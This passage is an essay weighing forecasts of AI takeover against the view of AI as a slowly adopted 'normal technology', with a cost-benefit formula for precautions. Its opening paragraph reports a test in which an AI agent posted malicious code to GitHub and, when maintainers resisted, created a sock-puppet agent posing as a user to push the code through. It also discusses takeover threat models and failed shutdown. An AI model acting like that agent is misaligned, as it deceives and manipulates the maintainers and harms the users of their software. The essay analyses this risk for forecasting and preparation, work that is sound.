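Some small-scale evidence supports that explanation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test, cited by Christiano, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub as part of a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. This shows that a model can deceive people in pursuit of a task. That is still far from defeating a government, and most of the uncertainty in the forecast is about whether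 models will get from one to the other.

The forecast requires AI companies to keep developing their models quickly, which they have strong commercial reasons to do, and governments and companies to fail to stop a dangerous system. It does not depend on millions of people doing unrewarded work, as the Semantic Web did. A small group of people could also seize power using AI systems that obeyed them. That would not be a takeover by Christiano's definition, though it might look much the same to everyone else.

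A forecast of "no change" would put the chance of an AI takeover close to zero, and it has been right every year so far. That record is weak evidence for the forecast, because until recently no machine was capable enough to make a takeover a serious possibility. The same kind of forecast failed badly on mathematics once AI systems became good enough at it.

Christiano's interests could lead him to overstate or understate the risk. He runs the Alignment Research Center, which works on this problem and may benefit from public concern. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, and that he admits few people share this view. Such a pause could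 be expensive for OpenAI, so his warning is hard to dismiss as advertising for the company.

### A forecast that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a sceptical forecast. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is trivial.

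They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people who make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Progress at one stage can be quick while another is slow, so it is important to test claims about capability and adoption separately:

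| Subject | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI keeps improving quickly | The best scores on newly written, difficult tests stay flat for two years |
| Capability | AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research | Reviewers who don't know who wrote the papers accept agents' work as often as researchers' |
| Adoption | Transformative economic effects take decades | Output per hour in the United States grows by more than 4% a year on average over any five years before 2040 |
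| Control | People and organisations stay in control of AI | A government or AI company tries for 30 days to shut down an AI system and fails |

Both claims about capability come from *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which reports that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This claim describes 2026, so it could soon be out of date even if it was correct. Constantin mentions hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Those results do not refute the claim about adoption, and a hospital that still uses fax machines does not show that AI models are weak. People on both sides of the argument make the mistake of treating evidence about capability as evidence about adoption, or the reverse.

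The forecast relies mainly on what people and organisations have to do. An AI system might find a promising drug in a week, but a company still has to test it on patients for years. Arguments about work and reward did well in forecasts about the web, which supports this forecast. But software came to use web pages even though their owners were reluctant to add markup, because language models learned to read ordinary text. AI could similarly get around slow organisations, for instance if new companies built around AI took their customers.

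Past technologies are an imperfect guide to how long adoption takes. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the most out of electric motors, while a new AI model can reach its users over the internet within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that delivery was never the slow part and that people still have to change how they work. They also admit that the effects of technology on society are hard to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that delusions linked to chatbots surprised most observers, while widely predicted election manipulation had not happened.

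Their forecast is close to a baseline. US output per hour has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1947, so "no sudden transformation" is a fairly safe prediction for most five-year periods. The forecast would deserve more credit if AI became able to do most office work and the economy still changed slowly, because many people expect such AI to change the economy quickly.

The forecast has also become harder to prove wrong. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of sudden AI takeoff. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. The qualification is sensible, but the trend in research efficiency and Christiano's warning both concern such a discontinuity. Unless Narayanan says beforehand what would count as one, he could explain away any sudden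 change as the exception. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research, and a published threshold for those tests would largely solve the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor have reasons of their own to stick to their view. They renamed their newsletter after it, planned a book about it for 2027, and founded a research organisation with Bommasani on similar ideas in November 2026. They give no probabilities and describe their forecast as the median outcome, so they are not promising that nothing drastic will happen.

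### Two misuses of old forecasts

The failure of an earlier AI forecast is a good reason to doubt a new one that relies on the same method, but people often dismiss new forecasts that don't. Someone who concluded in 2005, from Lenat's failed forecast, that machines would never understand language would have been wrong, even though typing in common sense didn't work. Cyc's failure is a good reason to doubt a new plan to write down common sense by hand, but a poor reason to doubt Christiano, whose argument concerns trained models that already exist.

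Old forecasts give a reason to doubt his dates, since forecasters before 2012 usually predicted advances far too early. But since 2020, experts have often predicted them too late. His dates could therefore be too early or too late, and doubting them is not a reason to dismiss the danger.

The opposite mistake is to trust a forecaster because he was right in outline long ago. Kelly was right in 2005 that people would teach machines by captioning photographs, but wrong that the web itself would do the learning. Anyone who invested in a self-teaching web because his general picture was convincing would probably have lost their money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016, except for the timing. AI has become far more capable since then,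 which fits Christiano's picture but would also fit one in which capable AI stays under control, so it does little to confirm the part about a takeover.

Some bold forecasts will be right in outline even if none of the forecasters has special insight. If 20 people each make a forecast with an independent 10% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. People will remember and quote whoever was right. A better test of a forecaster than one success is whether they also got the mechanism right and how many of their other forecasts failed.

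### Why an uncertain forecast can justify preparation

People insure their houses without expecting a fire. In the same way, it can make sense to prepare for something that a forecast calls unlikely. A precaution is worth its cost on average if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss that the precaution would prevent, and C is the cost of the precaution.

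Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion. Better security at AI companies would cost $2 billion and prevent 1% of the loss, or $100 billion, so it is worth paying for if the chance of disaster is above 2%. A long halt to AI development would cost $500 billion and prevent half of the loss, or $5 trillion, so it is worth paying for only if the chance is above 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% should therefore both support the security measures, but only the second should support the halt.

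Patel (2026) hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave a chance of more than 50% that rapid self-improvement would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. They agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

The formula can also account for Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If they are right, C includes this harm as well as the money spent, so such measures are worthwhile only at a higher probability. The objection is much weaker against precautions that would be useful anyway, such as protecting AI models from theft or making hospitals and power grids more resilient.

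A forecaster who assumes a large enough loss, L, can justify almost any measure, however unlikely the event, so the forecaster should have some evidence both for the probability and for the claim that the measure would work. Christiano's case for better security is stronger than his case for a takeover by a particular date, because intruders have already got into AI companies' systems. He told Patel that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently had "extremely unsophisticated actors" inside them.

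Waiting for certainty is risky because preparation takes time. Christiano thinks that fixing AI companies' security would take months, possibly as long as a year. If he is right, companies that wait for clear signs of danger may not finish in time. He also thinks it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. Running tests that could answer this is a small step compared with halting development, and the results would also be useful to people who expect such AI to be decades away.
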